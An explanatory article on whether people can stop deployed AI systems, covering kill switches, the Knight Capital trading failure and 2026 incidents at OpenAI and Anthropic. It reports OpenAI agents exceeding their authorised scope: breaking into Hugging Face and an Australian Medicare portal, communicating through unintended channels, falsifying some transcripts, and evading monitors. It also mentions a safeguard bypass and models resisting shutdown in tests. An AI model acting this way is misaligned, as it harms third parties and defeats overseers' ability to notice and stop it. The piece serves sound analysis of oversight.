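# Can people still stop AI systems? Human oversight, kill switches and autonomous weapons

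## What it takes to stop a working AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people able to watch, correct and stop AI systems while they are running. It concerns deployed systems, which are in use by their developer, customers or an armed force rather than still in training. Some deployed systems only produce text. Others are agents, which carry out tasks by acting on computers or networks, and a few steer weapons. When oversight fails to constrain a system that acts on its own, specialists call this a loss of control.

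The usual answer to the worry is a kill switch, which can be any prepared means of stopping a system quickly, such as a software command, a withdrawal of access or a cut in power. Today's large models have no physical off button, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Much can go wrong even when a system makes no attempt at evasion, and most of the difficulties start with its physical location.

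### Where a model runs

An AI model is a large file of numbers (its weights) together with the software that runs them on specialised chips. Its developer can copy the file as often as demand requires, so switching off one server leaves the other copies running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the American company runs its Claude models. One copy of a Claude model is too big for a single chip and is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic serves customers through its own programming interface and through two other companies' cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and it uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

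The same document shows how long one change took to reach every installation of a model. In August 2025 a fault began to send some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which had reached all of its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September. A model runs as a number of installations, some of them on other companies' clouds, and an instruction has to reach each one. The two weeks don't measure how fast Anthropic could withdraw a model in an emergency, because cutting off access is simpler than making a repair that needs checking on every kind of hardware.

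Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run those models at home, in a company's server room or on board a vehicle. The developer can stop supporting such a model but cannot recall the copies or shut them down.

No single switch stops a working AI system, so companies build layers of smaller stops. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software firm Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials (the passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs for its task. The underlying model keeps running, but the agent loses access to everything it was working on. MuleSoft says the order holds even if an agent tries to get around it, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Another approach is to grade responses by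 severity, which one scheme does in six steps.

A more drastic proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. Whoever issues the licences could then cut off a system's computing power wherever it ran. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but the think tank accepts that they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

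### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How quickly a person can intervene depends on their role in controlling the machine. The standard terms for these roles come from the debate on robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted these weapons by the amount of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates these three positions with the American military's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

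The terms have since spread to automated processes of every kind, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines them broadly as direct involvement, oversight and absence. A person in the loop must approve each action, as a clerk does when signing off every payment that a program proposes. A person on the loop watches and can veto, like an engineer who monitors agents on a screen and has the power to halt them. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene once the system has started.

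These labels describe an arrangement on paper, which can differ from what happens in practice. Human Rights Watch (2013) classed weapons as fully autonomous even if a human is technically on the loop, when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. This can happen because the machine acts faster than anyone can follow, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts.

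### Four conditions for a successful stop

Stopping a working AI system takes four things. Someone has to notice the problem in time, and someone with authority has to be willing to act. The order has to take effect wherever the system runs, and people have to be able to manage without the system.

How quickly people must stop an AI system depends on how fast the harm grows. In the Sonnet 4 case, users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like ordinary feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to customers' conversations, made the fault harder to find. The fault caused nothing worse than poor answers. The large developers now rely on other AI systems to watch for dangerous behaviour, with mixed results so far. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports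 that half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and that the monitor reliably caught only eight.

An engineer who sees a fault may have no authority to shut down a service that thousands of customers pay for, and a manager who has that authority will consider the cost of a false alarm. One remedy is to make pausing the default. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, staff who receive an alert about an agent must now pause its activity unless they can identify the alert as false within 30 minutes. If a company will not act, the state can intervene, provided it has shutdown power, the legal authority to order a system or data centre to stop.

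An order to stop an AI system takes effect everywhere only if whoever gives it can reach every copy. When one company hosts the model on its own machines, this depends mostly on preparation. When the model runs on other companies' clouds, it depends on their cooperation. If the weights have been published, reaching every copy may be impossible.

The last condition, which people tend to overlook, is a fallback. A hospital or bank that withdraws an AI system needs the older system, a simpler tool or a manual procedure to replace it. Without a fallback, it may already be in a state of operational dependence, meaning it cannot do its work at an acceptable level without the AI system. Dependence also makes officials less willing to stop the system, because an official who knows that a stop will close hospital wards has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

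Members of the public have little direct power to stop a working AI system. President Trump has spoken of "a little gear" that "we" will have for stopping a robot that misbehaves, but the company that runs a commercial model and the firms that host it control the means of stopping it, as an army does for a weapon. A user can close an account, but this ends the service only for that user. Otherwise, people can act only indirectly, through what they buy or refuse to buy and by voting for governments that write laws and command armed forces. Elections and boycotts take months or years, while an emergency may last minutes, so any influence the public has comes almost entirely beforehand, over the switches that companies and governments prepare and the people they authorise to use them.

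### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The four conditions are easiest to see in a well-documented, technically simple case. On 1 August 2012 an automated program went out of control at Knight Capital, an American broker-dealer (a firm that trades shares for customers and on its own account). Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States in 2011 and 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructs the morning in detail. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

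The program, SMARS, was a router that split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to trading venues. Knight stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a parent order was complete, and nobody retested the old code. In late July 2012 technicians installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, but one technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and no one did.

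When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders from customers into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 every second, in 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions, or over $10 million for each minute the program ran.

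Someone could have noticed the problem before the market opened. Between 8:01 that morning and the opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff did see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. People at Knight therefore knew very early that something was wrong, but they did not know which system was causing it.

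Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router, SMARS, kept trading. The firm had no procedure for halting SMARS when it misbehaved and no supervisory procedures for handling a serious incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC does not describe anyone refusing to shut the router down. Nobody in particular seems to have been responsible for that decision, so the staff tried to find the cause first.

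Knight controlled all eight servers, so reaching them should have been easy. But in one attempt to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the flood of orders grew. Acting on a partial understanding of the fault did more damage than doing nothing would have, which is an argument for a switch that cuts off the whole system without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

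The SEC brought no charge on the remaining condition, managing without the system. SMARS handled one per cent or more of American share trading, so disconnecting it for an hour would have lost Knight business and some goodwill, but surely would have done less damage than a minute or two of the actual malfunction. Knight also knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut themselves down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but nobody had fitted such a stop to the router.

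### The switches that trading firms must have now

Knight's failure also breached existing law. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first penalty under it (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to set limits in advance, so that their systems block orders that are plainly erroneous or would take the firm past a capital threshold. SEC guidance adds that these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A kill switch is only recommended. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's own supervisory body, advised firms in *Regulatory Notice 15-09* to consider a mechanism for disabling an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps".

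European law goes further and makes the switch compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also remains in force in a British version, requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they trade on. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) clarifies that a firm can use separate systems and procedures for this, as long as a single decision by the firm can cancel all the orders at once. This is a sensible standard for any system that runs in many places, including AI models.

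Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because its orders became completed trades within moments. Other articles of the regulation are more relevant to its case. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading as it happens, and the firm must test its lines of communication so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency. In effect, the law also requires a fallback. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, have another way to manage the orders and positions left open, and test these arrangements every year.

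Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member is technically unable to do so, when the order book fills with erroneous duplicates, or when the venue's operator or the public authority has ordered a suspension. If a firm were as confused as Knight was, the venue could act too.

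It is less certain how well firms follow these rules. The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Most understood their obligations, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, but the regulator found weaknesses in governance, testing and the deployment of new code, the step where Knight had gone wrong. American examiners still find firms that set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order from them, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. In February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued a briefing to align national supervisors, whose practices had diverged on pre-trade controls, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. The briefing also touches on artificial intelligence, which trading firms increasingly use in their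 algorithms.

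## OpenAI's agents in 2026: how long it took to notice and stop them

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop a large group of its AI agents that had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were less predictable than Knight's router, which repeated one mistake at great speed, and they kept finding ways to go further. OpenAI began stopping them eight days after the attack started, and by then the attack was over.

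The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it builds into its products. A research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI had not released the research model and never meant to, but its agents were acting on real computers, including some that belonged to other people.

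The best figures for the size of the attack come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 made contact with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR did not investigate how OpenAI responded, so OpenAI's own account is almost the only source on the response.

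OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) between them date the main events as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control an internal software service, and take it offline |
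| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives |
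| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through the company's internal systems. The agents had gone from a single server process to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

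According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July. It could close its own systems, rebuild the affected servers and replace stolen credentials, but only OpenAI could end the agents' runs, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew. A large share of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

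On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse in its investigation. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The company now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an emergency.

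### Twenty-two days from alert to stop

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. The alert of 27 June concerned suspicious traffic inside its research network. The staff on call correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents and saw that the agents were communicating through a channel nobody had intended, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff probably expected some hacking because the test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack.

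A week later, heavy use by the agents brought down an internal software service. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by the next day. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were back on the internet. Like the staff at Knight, the responders only partly understood the fault when they repaired the service and gave the agents access to it again.

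OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how far the communication went or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

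Even on 19 July, the response was slow compared with how fast the agents worked. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. That is a respectable time for a security team to investigate an ambiguous alert on a Sunday.

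OpenAI doesn't say who, before the incident, had the authority to order a stop. The on-call staff gave advice about stopping a run. In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that staff didn't know this in June. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have had any power over the agents, although legislators introduced a bill on government-ordered shutdowns after the incident.

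Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after the incident, the burden is on whoever wants to keep a suspicious run going. The most severe alerts now trigger calls to staff at any hour. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test when nobody answers the call, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. People would then no longer decide whether to stop those runs, but they would presumably still decide whether to restart them. That seems right, since losing some computing time to a false alarm in a research test is less serious than missing a real problem that can expose another company's passwords.

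OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about an attack it had already studied in detail. Staff had also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and did not act on it. Better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had been ready to stop in response to an alert.

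### What OpenAI switched off

Once OpenAI decided to act, it stopped the agents in stages. Responders first ended the active tests. On 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that everything running on the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which few people had been using.

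OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to reach the last known copy of a model that had never left the company and that only a small number of its staff used. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access, so ending the original runs would not have been enough. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents resisted when responders ended their runs, although some models have acted to avoid being shut down in laboratory tests since 2025.

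OpenAI's products kept running throughout, and the company reports no effect on their availability. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale because the version sold to customers had safeguards that the tested version lacked. Stopping the tests was therefore much easier than stopping a system in daily use would be. No hospital or bank depended on ExploitGym, and OpenAI could do without it, though this delayed its own research. OpenAI placed the review that followed under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026), but the technical report does not describe the committee ordering any of the stops.

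### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

The search for similar incidents turned up a case that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some of the information it was looking for. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

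No one stopped this agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and messages, shows how slowly the news reached the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, it e-mailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message nearly 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the officials who coordinate national cyber security nine days after the e-mail was sent.

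The Australian government thus lost more than a week through its own procedures, but OpenAI had known for at least four weeks before it wrote to the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He was probably right, judging by the data taken, but monitoring failed more badly than in the attack on Hugging Face because the Australian government had noticed nothing.

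At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and said his colleagues had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. They had also seen the breach as a technical matter for technical staff, he said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now promises to tell the affected party at once, even if its information is incomplete.

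There is some evidence that this has helped. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had reported a later breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Finding past incidents is much harder. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models search about 50 petabytes of records, going back as far as November 2025. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations could do little to contain the damage until they heard, and some may have heard many months late.

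### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI also stopped some of its training, in stages. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and applied only to the newest models OpenAI intended to release. The company also moved staff to security and safety work and held back its largest planned training run. Smaller training runs, tests and products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run started again on 28 August, two days after the incident reports came out.

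The September pause was shorter but broader. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, weeks after OpenAI tightened its rules. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, and restarted them on 1 October after 11 days. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their access. Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

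In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to its authorised scope. The decision did not affect models already on the market. Withholding a new model is the easiest way for a company to stop one, at least technically, because there are no customers to cut off and no copies to find on other companies' servers.

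OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it ended. Outsiders have checked only some of the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As far as is publicly known, OpenAI is still training its most advanced models in December 2026. In Australia, the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. OpenAI has told the Australian parliament that it would welcome a duty to report such incidents.

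### Ordinary security failures?

One could see all this as a badly configured test followed by the sort of security failure that companies have every year. Hugging Face took a fairly mild view. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. One of his engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

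The details of the test support this view. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had left these agents working on them for a very long time with their usual safeguards turned off. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The human errors were familiar too, since security teams often misjudge alerts and large companies often fail to pass on what one team knows to another.

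Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, cites as a precedent the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. He asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer fraud law if this was just another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. He adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

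One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses, and thinks it might be the last. On this view, a badly configured test cannot by itself explain the agents' conduct, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others in the same test refused to take part. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but METR did not set out to confirm this. If agents learn to alter those logs, people will find it much harder to notice misconduct in time to stop it.

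The Medicare case is the strongest evidence against blaming the test. The agent was looking up health spending, a task that many customers might give an agent, and it broke into a government server when it was refused. It was not being tested on hacking and had not been left with an impossible exploit to find. However, it lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case does not show that a commercial agent would do the same.

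The two views differ mainly over the agents. The "ordinary failure" account is largely correct about the people involved, but that is not reassuring. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading AI safety specialists, could end the agents' runs itself, and would not have harmed any customer by doing so. Its staff still let the tests continue after the first alert. A hospital or government department using the same kind of agent will usually have fewer specialists and more to lose by switching it off.

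## The order that switched off two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models that were already on the market. By contrast, no customer depended on the tests that OpenAI stopped a month later. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and several lawyers doubted its legal basis, but both models were offline less than five hours after it arrived.

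The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came out on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, and its filters block requests that might help someone break into computers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair software weaknesses under a programme called Project Glasswing.

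### From a phone call to a shutdown

That week researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to Claude, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already told Anthropic when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat to national security.

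The formal order, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

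Lutnick had not technically ordered a shutdown, since a company that could check its users' passports could have kept serving Americans. But he seems to have known that the ban would lead to one. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post, copied on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the model could not stay available under such a ban, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

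The government had used the same method on a smaller scale some weeks earlier, when it asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off one customer or all of them without changing the model.

### An export licence as an off switch

Export controls normally keep goods, software and technical data from reaching particular countries or buyers. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to American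 chip firms about specific Chinese customers. It had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner in the world.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. An export control expert told reporters that the department had never before used the emerging-technology power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

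It was not obvious that anything had crossed a border. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models through the cloud. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

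Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They had to ask these basic questions six days after the shutdown because the government had not published its order.

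### What the government feared

Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific reason. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which Anthropic published the same evening, said the company understood that the reported bypass was the cause. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

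Anthropic later reported that several less capable models had matched Fable 5's results, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said in a PBS interview with Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report made the same point and thought the government had overreacted. According to Anthropic, testers from Lutnick's department eventually agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

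Officials may have had other reasons. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that they had already approved, including a South Korean firm they suspected of links to China. Relations were already poor because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Another report, based on a single source, said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

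On the public evidence, the bypass alone looks like a weak reason for a worldwide ban. The worries about China might be a stronger reason, but the government has not shown the evidence behind them, so nobody outside it can say whether the order prevented any harm. The government did better than Knight Capital or OpenAI in one respect, because someone with authority acted within a day of hearing a warning. But officials who act that fast will sometimes stop a system that was no more dangerous than its competitors, and a secret order makes such mistakes hard to spot.

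### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Anthropic wrote that it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few customers can have built much around it in that time. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that some colleagues were sorry they never got to try it. Opus 4.8 and all the other Claude models kept running, so most people could go back to whatever they had used the week before.

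Some users clearly lost more. Legion told the court that the order threatened its existence. Security researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, who look for weaknesses in software before criminals find them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost Fable 5. They had, but a hospital could hardly have come to depend on the model in three days. The same order would have been much harder to cope with after two years of use, when staff might have redesigned their work around Fable 5 and Anthropic might have retired the older models.

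The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved users, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. In a letter seen by Axios, Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off until he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring it worldwide the next day.

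Anthropic's only technical change was to train a new filter. By the company's own figures, the filter blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported and passes those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly more restricted product.

Under the other terms, government testers will get early access to any future Anthropic model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to its safeguards. Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.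 The government can therefore repeat the shutdown with another letter unless a court rules that it can't.

Other developers have probably taken note of the order. On 26 June, after a request from the White House, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI agreed to this without the government needing to send it an export control letter. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that OpenAI said it did not think this should become the long-term default.

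### Allies who had no say

The order also cut off users in countries allied with the United States, whose governments had no say in it. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, while foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for it when the controls ended. Many of them probably still had an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given it to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), and the company said the order affected only the two new models.

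Politicians reacted more to what the order implied for the future than to what they had lost that week. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected responses from across Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, treated access to the best models as a question of national defence. TechYes reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, spoke of the risk of relying on a single partner.

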